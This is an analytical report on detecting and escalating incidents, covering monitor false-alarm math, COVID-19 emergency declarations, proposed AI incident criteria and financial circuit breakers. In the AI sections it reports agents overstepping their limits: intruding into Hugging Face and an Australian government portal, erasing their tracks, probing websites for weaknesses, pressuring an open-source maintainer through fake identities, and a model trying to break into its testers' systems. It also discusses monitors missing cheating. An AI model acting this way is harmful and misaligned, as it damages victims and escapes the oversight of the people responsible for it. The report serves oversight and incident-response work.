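Suppose a developer monitors 10,000 agent runs, and in one of them the agent does something dangerous. The detector catches 99 per cent of dangerous runs and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. It will almost certainly catch the dangerous run, but it will also flag about 100 of the 9,999 harmless ones, so only about 1 per cent of its alarms are real. In general, if p is the share of runs that are dangerous, s the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of harmless runs that it wrongly flags, then:

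share of alarms that are real = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is 0.0001, s is 0.99 and f is 0.01, which gives 0.0098, so about 1 per cent of flagged runs are dangerous. Catching every dangerous run would barely change that share, but cutting the rate of wrong flags from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would raise it to 9 per cent. Improving a detector for rare events therefore mostly means reducing its false alarms, though a stricter detector usually misses more real events.

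Another option is to put the flagged runs through a second test. The table shows what happens if each test is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are independent of the others'.

| Tests a run must fail | Chance of catching the dangerous run | Expected false alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99% | 100 | 1% |
| Two | 98% | 1 | 50% |
| Three | 97% | 0.01 | 99% |

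It is hard to make a second test independent of the first. If the second test repeats half of the first test's false alarms, about 50 false alarms remain, and only 2 per cent of all the alarms left are real. FirstEnergy's backup computer was not independent, since it inherited the stalled program. AEP's instruments did not rely on that program, and their readings were correct.

A record of network traffic does not depend on what an AI agent wrote, but a model that checks the agent's transcripts may share its blind spots. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion had to rely on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the attack, to analyse the evidence. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports that, according to Ajeya Cotra of METR, the researchers did not believe this agent had deceived them but could not confirm that it had not.

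### Turning alarms into action

Several signals may together justify an alarm even if each is too weak to justify one alone, as happened at Hugging Face. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 runs is dangerous, and that each of four independent signs, such as an odd login, is ten times as common in dangerous runs as in harmless ones. Seeing one sign raises the chance of danger to about 1 in 1,000, and seeing all four raises it to about 1 in 2. By 15:37 on the day of the blackout, FirstEnergy had heard from AEP, MISO and two power stations, but nobody put their reports together.

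The more an action costs, the surer responders need to be. Acting is worthwhile if the chance that the alarm is real, multiplied by the loss that acting would prevent, exceeds the cost. If pausing one agent costs €1,000 and would prevent a loss of €1 million, a chance of more than 0.1 per cent is enough, so the developer should pause the agent after a single alarm. If preventing the same loss means shutting down the whole service at a cost of €200,000, the chance must exceed 20 per cent, and the developer needs to run the second test before acting. This is why alarms have tiers, with a weak signal leading to a cheap, reversible step and a confirmed one to a costly step.

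Tiers also reduce the number of false alarms engineers have to check, which makes them less likely to start ignoring the pager. If each alarm takes 20 minutes to check, the 101 alarms from a single test take almost 34 hours, while the two that remain after a second test take 40 minutes.

The remaining alarms should page a named person at any hour, and a deputy if that person does not answer. Whoever receives the page must be able to stop the activity or reach someone who can. Hugging Face's alert paged nobody, and FirstEnergy's pages reached people who could repair a computer but had no control over the grid.

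### Who can notice an AI incident first

An AI incident leaves different traces in different places. Four kinds of organisation might see the first sign, and none of them sees everything.

| Observer | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The instructions, written reasoning and actions of models on its own servers, across many customers | Damage inside other organisations, and models that others run on their own computers |
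| Cloud provider | Which accounts use which machines, how heavily, and where their traffic goes | What a model is doing and why |
| Victim | Strange logins, changed files and unusual traffic in its own systems | Who or what is responsible, and who else is affected |
| Outside researcher | Patterns across several organisations, and any records that companies share | Private systems, and most events as they happen |

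A developer can see the most, but it also has the most to read. Axios reports that investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion had to sift through more than 70,000 messages and files and 1,300 transcripts in six days. A cloud provider has less information, since a dangerous test and an ordinary one may use the same machines in similar ways. It is better placed to notice an agent renting extra computers or a stolen account suddenly running a large model.

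The company that deploys an AI system is often both an observer and the victim of an incident. *SoK* describes a hypothetical grid operator that uses a vendor's AI assistant. Someone tampers with the documents the assistant consults, and it recommends a plausible but unsafe action. The operator, short of time and tired of constant alerts, accepts the advice. Diagnosis takes longer because it is unclear whether the vendor or the operator is responsible for investigating. *SoK* proposes judging such systems partly by the time from detection to containment, which would at least show how long the delay lasted.

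Even an organisation that is looking for misbehaviour can miss it. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, built a monitor to catch models cheating in its tests. Staff revised it several times to reduce false alarms, and treat its count of cheating attempts as a minimum because it may miss some. In one test, which a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. This set off a security alert, which provided evidence separate from the model's transcript.

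The first person to see a sign of trouble may also be someone with no connection to the test. *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026) describes another of the institute's tests, in which an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used fake online identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. A maintainer in this position sees only messages from people who seem impatient. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after reporting the incident in August. It has since added monitoring of tests as they run, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

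### How long detection took in 2026

The longest known delay of 2026 involved a breach in Australia. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to a government portal, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026). The portal belonged to Services Australia, which administers the public health insurance scheme Medicare. Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026) reports that the agents did not reach individuals' medical records.

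OpenAI discovered the breach in August, at least six weeks after it happened. It told the Australian authorities in September, almost three months after the breach, through a general email address (Gibson, 2026, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*). A message to a general address can easily go unseen. OpenAI apologised for its handling of the response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

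The Hugging Face intrusion, by comparison, was detected within days, probably in part because the agents were more conspicuous, taking thousands of actions a day. The agents in Australia began with simple tasks involving public data, and a website built to answer such requests is unlikely to flag them.

The agents later created private accounts and temporary email addresses and tried to erase traces of their activity, according to findings by the outside firm Asymmetric Security, reported in The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says* (2026). The firm could not determine whether the cover-up was deliberate. Either way, deleted records cannot alert the victim.

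Outside researchers have found related behaviour on other sites. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data* that Transluce, an AI research organisation, found that agents had probed data providers for weaknesses during routine tasks. A single provider might see only a few odd requests and reasonably ignore them, while someone comparing several providers can see a pattern. But such research usually comes too late to stop the event that prompted it.

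These cases are too few to give a typical detection time, and they probably make detection look faster than it is, because unnoticed incidents are missing from the record. Developers may also be finding it harder to detect incidents themselves. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. If that continues, more of the first warnings will have to come from network records and victims, and developers will need someone on duty who takes calls from strangers seriously.

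## Declaring an emergency before the evidence is complete

People who recognise a danger may lack the authority to deal with it until there is a declaration, a formal decision that an event is an emergency. A declaration grants powers, releases money or imposes duties. A plan can name a trigger, a condition fixed in advance that sets off a declaration, a halt or a report. But someone still has to judge whether the condition has been met, usually while many of the facts are missing.

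COVID-19 shows how long it can take to declare an emergency and act on it. The World Health Organization (WHO) learned of the outbreak on 31 December 2019 and declared an international emergency 30 days later. Many governments then waited until March to take strong measures.

### The alarm in January

On 30 December 2019, health officials in Wuhan sent the city's hospitals two urgent notices about pneumonia cases of unknown cause. WHO heard of the outbreak the next day in three ways, according to the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness & Response's *COVID-19* (2021). Taiwan's disease control agency saw press coverage and emailed WHO, a disease-monitoring website published a machine translation of a Chinese press report, and WHO's office in China noticed a public bulletin describing 27 cases.

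Verification went more slowly. WHO asked China for information on 1 January and alerted all governments on 5 January, but its first mission did not reach Wuhan until 20 January. By then Chinese scientists had published the virus's genome, and Thailand and Japan had each confirmed a case. *Comparing the Scope and Efficacy of COVID-19 Response Strategies in 16 Countries* recounts that Wuhan's health commission had reported no evidence that the virus passed from person to person. On 20 January, Chinese experts announced on national television that it did pass between people and had infected health workers.

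The International Health Regulations, the treaty that governs such alerts, require countries to assess an urgent event within 48 hours and to report a potential international emergency to WHO within another 24. Countries must report an event that meets at least two of four conditions: it seriously affects public health, it is unusual or unexpected, it carries a significant risk of international spread, and it carries a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions. WHO's Director-General then decides whether to declare an emergency, after hearing from a committee of experts.

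The committee first met on 22 and 23 January and was split. Outside China, there were then nine reported cases and no deaths, according to WHO. The Director-General said that the outbreak was an emergency in China and might become a global one. China locked down Wuhan on the second day of the meeting. The committee met again the following week and recommended a declaration, which the Director-General made on 30 January. By then there were 98 cases in 18 countries outside China.

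The Independent Panel believes that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January. The disease was new, it had crossed borders, and the Chinese experts had already confirmed that it passed between people, so this judgement does not rest only on hindsight. In its interim report, quoted by The Journal (2021), the Panel also questioned why the committee did not meet before the third week of January. If the committee had met a week earlier, it would have had much weaker evidence.

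### The lost month

When the committee recommended the declaration, it said that countries could still interrupt the spread if they found and isolated cases early, traced contacts and promoted social distancing. Only a minority of countries began comprehensive measures. On 11 March, with 118,000 cases reported in 114 countries, WHO was alarmed by the inaction and called the outbreak a pandemic. Many governments finally acted, although the Regulations did not use or define the word "pandemic" and the declaration of 30 January had already been WHO's highest alert.

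The Independent Panel says governments waited because they did not fully appreciate the threat or know how to respond, and because waiting seemed less harmful than acting while the consequences were uncertain. An earlier declaration might therefore have changed little by itself. Many governments' six-week delay after 30 January probably did more damage than the week between the committee's two meetings.

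Britain's experience supports this reading. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) finds that all four of the country's governments underestimated the threat, partly because of misleading assurances that Britain was well prepared. In *Module 2 Report*, the Inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, describes February 2020 as a lost month. The governments knew that in a reasonable worst case the virus would infect up to 80 per cent of the population, and it was becoming clear that the test and trace system was inadequate, but they had no plan for a lockdown. On 16 March the UK government advised people to limit contact, and a mandatory lockdown followed on 23 March.

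The Panel also compared 28 countries and found that those that acted early fared much better. But several of the successful countries had reformed their emergency systems after the 2003 SARS epidemic, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of acting early from that of being better prepared.

### What a week's delay cost

Early studies suggested that COVID-19 cases doubled every five to seven days. *Challenges in control of COVID-19* (Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues, 2021) estimated from European case counts that they doubled about every three days before countries intervened. At that rate, a week's delay multiplies infections by about five (2^(7/3)). Someone who assumed a six-day doubling time would have expected them to little more than double. Estimates for individual countries ranged from 2.2 to 4.3 days, so a week's delay would multiply infections by about nine at the fastest rate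 and three at the slowest.

Governments also had to wait to see whether their measures worked. People took days to fall ill and more days to reach a hospital and get a test, so the effect of a measure usually took at least nine days to appear in the figures. If confirmed cases were doubling every three days, they could grow eightfold in that time. A government that tried a mild measure, waited for the results and then tried a stronger one could lose most of a month.

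Several teams have used models to estimate how many lives earlier action would have saved. For England, Knock, Whittles and colleagues (*Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, 2021) modelled how infection spread in the community, hospitals and care homes. They fitted the model to records of deaths, hospital admissions and tests, then reran it with the first lockdown a week earlier or later. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* used a second model of England and varied the timing of both the voluntary measures and the lockdown. For the United States, Sen Pei, Sasikiran Kandula and Jeffrey Shaman estimated how transmission fell from 15 March, then simulated the epidemic again with the same fall starting one or two weeks earlier. Their final figures are in *COVID-19 Projections*, from Columbia University Mailman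 School of Public Health.

| Place and model | Change | Deaths avoided | Counted until |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, first model | One week earlier | About 23,000 of 48,600 | 1 July 2020 |
| England, second model | One week earlier | About 34,000 | 1 June 2020 |
| United States | One week earlier | 32,335 (49%) | 3 May 2020 |
| United States | Two weeks earlier | 59,351 (91%) | 3 May 2020 |
| New York area | One week earlier | 16,950 (78%) | 3 May 2020 |

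In the New York estimate, 78 per cent fewer deaths means the week's delay multiplied deaths by about 4.5, which is close to the simple calculation. In the first English model the multiple is only 1.9. Two likely reasons are that people had already reduced their contacts before the lockdown and that infections in care homes kept rising after it began.

The UK Inquiry's estimate of 23,000 lives saved matches the first English model. GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* reports that the Oxford academics Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accuse the Inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as settled fact. They have a point about the precision. The model's 95 per cent interval for deaths under an earlier lockdown runs from 15,900 to 38,400, so the number of lives saved could range from about 10,000 to 33,000. Knock and colleagues also warn that an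 earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave, which a count ending on 1 July would miss.

All these models assume that the measures would have worked about as well a week earlier. People might have been less willing to stay at home before they saw hospitals filling up, and the Columbia team calls its assumptions idealised. Johns Hopkins' *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States*, a review of an early version of that study, adds that the study lumped different measures together and that its results apply mainly to dense cities. The models are therefore better evidence that acting a week earlier would have saved many lives than of exactly how many.

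### Why declarations come late

In January 2020, the International Health Regulations allowed the WHO's emergency committee to recommend either declaring a global emergency or raising no formal alarm. There was no category for an outbreak that might become a global emergency. If there had been an intermediate level, members who thought a full declaration was premature might still have voted for more testing and surveillance.

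WHO also followed a principle of basing its advice on the balance of existing evidence. It warned that the virus might pass between people and recommended precautions for health workers, but it did not tell governments to assume that the virus was spreading this way. The Independent Panel proposed that, for new respiratory diseases of this kind, governments should assume sustained spread between people unless the evidence specifically indicates otherwise.

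A declaration can also harm the country that raised the alarm. The Regulations are meant to prevent unwarranted travel and trade restrictions, and in January the committee recommended no travel restrictions. By 23 March, 174 countries had imposed some, according to *Canada's response to international travel during COVID-19 pandemic*. Scholars disagree about whether indiscriminate border closures broke the treaty. Either way, a government that expects to lose visitors and trade has a reason to delay its report.

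That reluctance matters because everyone else depends on the affected country for information. *Investigating the barriers and enablers to outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* notes that timely reporting requires a state to be able and willing to report. WHO had to negotiate its visit to Wuhan, and China was entitled to present its views to the committee that would judge the outbreak. Hallett says that scientists came to realise that China had substantially more serious cases than it officially reported.

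### The case for waiting

Officials also remembered being criticised for their response to H1N1 influenza in 2009. WHO declared an international emergency over the new strain that April and a pandemic in June. The disease proved milder than governments had feared, and several European countries had ordered far more vaccine than they used. In 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe criticised the response for wasting public money and spreading unjustified fear. It also objected to secrecy about the links between WHO's advisers and drug companies, although a later review under the International Health Regulations found no wrongdoing.

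The mild outcome does not prove that the declaration was wrong, because early reports from Mexico had suggested a more dangerous disease. But part of the problem was WHO's scale of pandemic phases, which then measured how widely a virus had spread but not how ill it made people, so a mostly mild disease could reach the highest phase.

Waiting can also bring useful information. *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* cites research showing that it is sometimes better to hold a measure in reserve while learning more about a disease. But the paper says an epidemic as fast as early COVID-19 leaves effectively no time for this until other measures have slowed it.

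Amendments to the Regulations that took effect in September 2025 added a new level, the "pandemic emergency". It covers an international emergency caused by an infectious disease that has spread widely, threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies, and needs rapid international action. WHO can declare one when there is a high risk of these effects, before they occur. The new level should end the confusion of February 2020 about which WHO declaration is the most serious. But because it sits above the existing emergency level, it doesn't help a committee decide whether to declare an emergency at all.

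### Eight criteria for AI incidents

An equivalent system for AI needs rules about which incidents deserve an international response. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria, some modelled on the Health Regulations and on the European Union's rules for computer failures in finance. Each incident falls into one of three categories: "escalate" (needs international coordination), "alert" (calls for support or shared information) or "discard" (needs no international response).

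An incident escalates, even if nobody has yet found any harm, when an AI system helps someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, when someone steals a model's weights, or when the developer loses control of the system. Other incidents escalate if the harm is severe and containing it requires several countries to work together. A near miss can produce an alert.

The table applies the criteria to the Hugging Face intrusion on 27 June, when OpenAI's staff investigated the security alert, and on 20 July, when the two companies discovered their connection. Some of the answers are debatable.

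| Criterion | 27 June 2026 | 20 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Did AI help cause the event? | Yes, staff had traced it to the test agents | Yes |
| 2. Do existing rules exclude it, for example as military? | No | No |
| 3. Is it one of the three events that escalate at once? | Unclear, agents had taken over a service but nobody had tried to stop them | Yes, agents had gained further access for hours after the alert of 19 July |
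| 4. Does it share a cause with earlier incidents? | Yes, if staff knew what colleagues had seen in May | Yes |
| 5. Is the harm severe or catastrophic? | No | Probably not |
| 6. Does containing it require several countries? | No | Possibly |
| 7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others? | No | None known |
| 8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness others may share? | Arguably | No, harm had occurred |
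| Result | Alert, or escalate if criterion 3 applies | Escalate |

The result for June depends on what "loss of developer control" means. If it means that agents have left their assigned task and taken over a system, the incident escalates two weeks before the first confirmed compromise of Hugging Face, but if it also requires a failed attempt to stop them, the incident escalates well after the intrusion. The looser definition would also cover many harmless oddities in tests, so the framework needs to specify which behaviour counts and how staff can check for it.

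Even with a precise definition, OpenAI would have had to apply it, because in June only OpenAI could see the agents' behaviour, much as China controlled access to Wuhan. Gomez and colleagues favour mandatory reporting because, they argue, developers see most early warnings but have the least incentive to report them.

### How the criteria performed

The team tested the framework on ten real incidents. For each, it asked whether the criteria would have triggered escalation, at which step, and based on which evidence available at the time. It then varied the details, such as the number of countries affected, to find where the result changed. The framework escalated five incidents, produced alerts for two and discarded three.

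It worked best on sudden, serious events in which AI's role was clear, such as a cyber-espionage campaign in which a Chinese-linked group used Anthropic's coding tool against targets in several countries. Harm that builds up from many small events was harder to classify. At its peak, the chatbot Grok generated about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented, but a single image might rate only 2 or 3 for severity, where 4 means severe and 5 catastrophic. The fourth criterion lets assessors group such events by their common cause and judge them together, as the European financial rules require.

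The first criterion can lead to the same demand for proof that slowed the response to COVID-19. The framework excluded an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. Assessors can record how confident they are about AI's role, which helps, but a rule modelled on the Panel's advice would have kept the case open until someone ruled AI out. However, applying that rule to every crime in which the suspect owned a phone with a chatbot would overwhelm the system with false alarms.

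The framework gives too little weight to how fast an incident spreads. Speed is only one part of the sixth criterion and cannot trigger escalation by itself. An agent that copies itself every hour but has so far done only moderate damage might not trigger escalation until it had caused severe harm, and by then responders may have run out of time.

The test covered only ten incidents, and the people who designed the framework also judged the results. The paper acknowledges that other assessors might answer differently. The sample also contains few of the minor faults that occur in an ordinary working week, so the test does not show how often the criteria would raise a false alarm.

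### Grading the severity

A graded scale gives officials more choices than yes or no. Nuclear regulators use the International Nuclear Event Scale, which runs from 1 to 7, with each level roughly ten times as severe as the one below. But the grade can lag behind events. Japan first rated the Fukushima accident of March 2011 at 4 and took a month to raise it to 7. A scale that measures only confirmed damage is more useful for describing an accident than for deciding how to respond to it.

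AI laws have a similar weakness. Gomez and colleagues point out that California's SB 53, which covers the most advanced models, treats the theft of a model's weights as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The law counts an event as a catastrophe only if it kills or seriously injures over 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. These thresholds are clear but leave out many serious events. The EU's AI Act instead refers to "serious harm" to health, without a measure that a developer could apply.

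The financial rules are a middle course. They set several thresholds for a failure, including whether it affects more than 10 per cent of users or 100,000 clients, lasts more than 24 hours, reaches at least two EU countries or costs more than €100,000. A company can check most of these within a day.

Numerical scores will miss some kinds of harm. In the test, the Grok images and a case of psychological harm to chatbot users each scored 3 in several categories but did not reach 4 in any. The scale had no way to add these scores together, so the team escalated both cases on its judgement of their combined effect. For continuing harms like these, the paper proposes measuring the normal rate and raising the alarm when it rises abnormally. For this to work, developers would have to agree on what to count, but at present they publish only occasional snapshots based on different definitions.

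### Acting before certainty

Even with better scales, nobody will know at first how serious an incident is. Meanwhile, responders can take steps that do little harm if the alarm turns out to be false. Hallett argues that if the pandemic restrictions of 16 March 2020 had started earlier, the lockdown might have been shorter, and conceivably unnecessary. The less drastic measure was an option only while case numbers were low.

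For an AI incident, such steps include pausing a test, cutting an agent's access to the internet, replacing passwords it may have seen and saving the records. The cost of a step and the chance that the alarm is real matter here as for any alarm, but so does the speed at which the harm grows while responders investigate. Let p be the chance that the alarm is real, C the cost of the step, H the harm if responders act at once, and m the factor by which the harm grows during the investigation. Acting at once is better if:

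p × H × (m − 1) > (1 − p) × C

The developer should pause at once if the expected extra harm from waiting exceeds the expected waste from acting on a false alarm. Suppose a pause costs €50,000, the harm so far would be €100,000 if the alarm is real, and an investigation takes 24 hours. If the harm doubles every 12 hours, it grows fourfold during the investigation, and an immediate pause is justified when the chance of a real incident exceeds about 14 per cent. If it doubles every three hours, it grows 256-fold, and a chance of about 0.2 per cent is enough.

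Responders will rarely know these numbers exactly, but they can prepare rough estimates for each kind of system before an incident. Pausing an internal test usually inconveniences only the developer, but cutting off a model that hospitals use can harm patients within minutes unless a substitute is ready.

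## Halting automatically when people are too slow

Even a pause that causes little disruption can come too late if a person has to order it. With a circuit breaker, people choose a limit in advance, and a program halts activity as soon as a measured quantity crosses it. US exchanges adopted such rules after share prices collapsed in October 1987, so financial markets have the longest record of automatic halts, some of which made matters worse.

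### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Share prices were already unusually volatile that afternoon, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 14:32 New York time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. An E-mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

Staff of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the crash in reports collected in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). They found that the seller had left the sale to a program designed to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

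This made the program sell faster as trading grew more frantic. If traders exchange 10,000 contracts in a minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If nervous traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 80,000 a minute, it sells 7,200, even though no new long-term buyer has arrived. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) found in *The Flash Crash* that volume per minute during the crash was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day.

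Fast trading firms bought many of the contracts at first. Other traders bought futures and sold the equivalent shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. By 14:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, the E-mini had lost 5.1 per cent in 13 minutes, and less than 1 per cent of the morning's standing offers to buy remained. In the last moments of the fall, sales of 1,100 contracts pushed the price down 12.75 points, or more than 1 per cent, in about half a second, according to testimony for the futures exchange (Duffy, 2010).

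The exchange's software then paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds to prevent a chain reaction among stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. The market reopened with an auction, which matched the waiting orders at a single price. The E-mini stabilised at once and rose 6.4 per cent over the next 23 minutes.

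The timing strongly suggests that the pause helped, though nobody can know what would have happened without it. Plenty of traders were willing to buy at the lower price, and the five seconds gave their programs time to send orders.

The pause did not cover shares, and many of them kept falling. Procter & Gamble fell about 36 per cent at its lowest, according to the SEC, and one stock that had opened above $40 traded at a penny before closing above $40 again. Between 14:40 and 15:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent above or below their 14:40 levels.

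After the market closed, exchange officials agreed to cancel these trades, which the SEC understood to involve 286 securities. The rule was quick to apply but arbitrary near the cutoff, since someone who had sold at a 59 per cent loss got nothing back. It also took shares from people who had bought at the bottom. Traders who expect the same next time have less reason to buy during a crash, when buyers are most needed.

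### What the fast traders did

Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 high-frequency trading accounts, which bought and sold constantly but held few contracts at any time. Over the previous three days, these accounts had handled about a third of all E-mini trading. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. Just before the pause they sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price dropped further.

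This was ordinary behaviour for the fast traders. In the final version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues report that the relationship between these traders' holdings and price changes was the same during the fall as on the three days before. In the 2014 version, they conclude that the fast traders contributed to the crash but did not cause it. Bellia, Christensen and colleagues (2020) are more critical in *High-Frequency Trading During Flash Crashes*. They find that fast traders use up other people's offers when these are scarcest, even when an exchange rewards them for supplying their own.

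The two findings are compatible, because a program can worsen a crash by doing what it does every day. A monitor that checked each trading program for unusual behaviour would have found little wrong with these 16 accounts. The pause responded to the price, which was the combined result of all the trading, so nobody had to identify a culprit first. That was fortunate, because the cause is still disputed. In 2015 US prosecutors charged the trader Navinder Singh Sarao with market manipulation, including the use of false orders shortly before the crash, according to Encyclopedia.pub.

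### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Two years later, software at Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of US share trading, ran out of control and nothing stopped it automatically. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the exchanges, but a technician missed one. That server still contained a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched this function on.

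The old function split a customer's order into many small ones and relied on a counter to stop when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere and did not retest the function. When the market opened on 1 August 2012, the eighth server therefore kept sending small orders after the customers' orders were complete. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades. Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

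The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes several chances to prevent or limit the loss. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the disused function. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30 a.m.

Once trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. Staff had to remember the limit themselves, because the monitoring screen did not display it. The screen also lagged when trading was heavy and could not stop orders. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, counting both purchases and sales. If these had grown at a steady rate, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second.

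Knight's engineers then made the fault worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made those servers run the old function too. Nobody had told the engineers when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so they looked for the cause while it kept trading. Disconnecting first would have cost Knight some business, but the engineers could then have guessed wrong about the cause without losing the firm another $10 million a minute.

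One of Knight's trading groups already had an automatic limit that shut down certain strategies when their losses grew too large. An SEC rule of November 2010 also required brokers to block orders automatically once they exceeded a preset limit. Knight reviewed its controls under the rule but did not consider that its order system might malfunction. After an earlier error cost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, Knight repaired only the system involved, much as OpenAI repaired one service in July 2026 and restarted its agents.

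A market-wide circuit breaker would have helped little, because Knight bought about as much as it sold and the fault barely moved the overall index. The SEC wanted a check immediately before orders left for the market. Knight had checks earlier in the process, but the fault arose after them. Comparing the orders entering the system with those leaving it would have exposed the problem quickly, since each customer order was producing almost 19,000 trades on average.

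### How a circuit breaker is designed

The designer of a breaker has to choose what to measure, where to set the limit, how long to pause, how much activity to stop and how to restart it. The table shows these choices for the E-mini pause of 2010 and for the two main US share-trading rules now in force.

| | E-mini pause, 2010 | Single-stock bands | Market-wide halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured quantity | Price move that stop orders would cause | Price compared with its average over the previous five minutes | Fall in the S&P 500 since the previous day's close |
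| Limit | 6 index points | 5% for most large companies, 10% for most others | 7%, 13% and 20% |
| Length of pause | 5 seconds | 5 minutes, which the exchange can extend by 5 | 15 minutes at 7% and 13%, rest of the day at 20% |
| Scope | One futures contract | One stock, on every exchange | All shares and related futures |
| Reopening | Auction | The stock's main exchange ends the pause, then all may trade | At a fixed time, or the next trading day |

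The single-stock rule, set out in the LULD ("limit up, limit down") Plan, has two stages. If a large company's shares have averaged $25 over the past five minutes, nobody may trade them below $23.75 or above $26.25. When the best offer to sell drops to $23.75, traders have 15 seconds to fill or cancel the offers at that price. If they don't, trading pauses. A brief shortage of buyers can therefore pass without a halt, while a real change in the company's value leads to a pause and a new price.

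The limits vary with share price and time of day. Shares priced between $0.75 and $3 have a 20 per cent band, since a few cents is a large percentage of a low price. The bands for large companies double in the last 25 minutes of the day, when heavy trading moves prices more. According to *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a guide from the SEC, a fall of 7 or 13 per cent does not halt the market from 15:25 onwards, because a pause so late could leave traders no time to finish trading.

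Exchanges are still adjusting the design. In May 2026 they asked permission to add a 20 per cent band for trading between 21:00 and 4:00, when there are few buyers and sellers. They admit in the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) that the band may keep prices from reflecting real news. They proposed it as a temporary rule that they would replace once they had data on how people trade at night.

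### How breakers have performed

Studies by the exchanges and the SEC's economists found that the single-stock bands reduced volatility, and the SEC made them permanent in 2019. But the bands had already failed a severe test on the morning of 24 August 2015, when share prices plunged. They set off more than 1,200 halts, most of them in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share.

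Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. That morning, many shares in the baskets had not started trading or were paused, so traders could not work out what the funds were worth. Many stopped offering to trade, and the funds' prices fell far below the value of the shares they held, which set off more halts. These halts protected individual securities but left traders with fewer of the prices they needed to value others.

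China's experience was worse. On 4 January 2016 its exchanges introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes when an index of large companies moved 5 per cent, and closed the market for the day at 7 per cent. The index reached both limits that day. On 7 January it fell 5 per cent within about 15 minutes of opening. After the pause, it took only a minute or two for the fall to reach 7 per cent, and the market closed before 10:00. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

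The American market-wide halt had a better record in March 2020, as investors reacted to the pandemic. It stopped trading on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, and had done so only once before, in October 1997, according to TD Ameritrade (2020). The index did not go on to reach the 13 per cent limit on any of the four days. The exchanges judged that the halts had calmed trading without causing harm, although they were assessing their own rule. The New York Stock Exchange applied to make the rule permanent the next year, in a filing that the SEC published as *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2021).

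### Does a nearby limit speed up selling?

Critics of circuit breakers argue that traders who see a halt coming hurry to sell before it, which makes the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect. Let q be the chance of a halt before a trader can sell, K the cost of being unable to sell during it, and c the cost of selling now instead of waiting for a better price. Selling early makes sense if:

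q × K > c

As the price nears the limit, q rises. K depends mostly on how long the halt lasts, so a limit that closes the market for the day should attract much more selling than one that pauses it for a few minutes.

The Chinese rule was close to the worst case. After the pause at 5 per cent, a further fall of two points would prevent anyone from selling until the next day. American traders had six points between the first limit and the second, and reaching the second would only have brought another 15-minute pause. The formula predicts both the second fall on 7 January 2016 and the absence of a second halt in March 2020.

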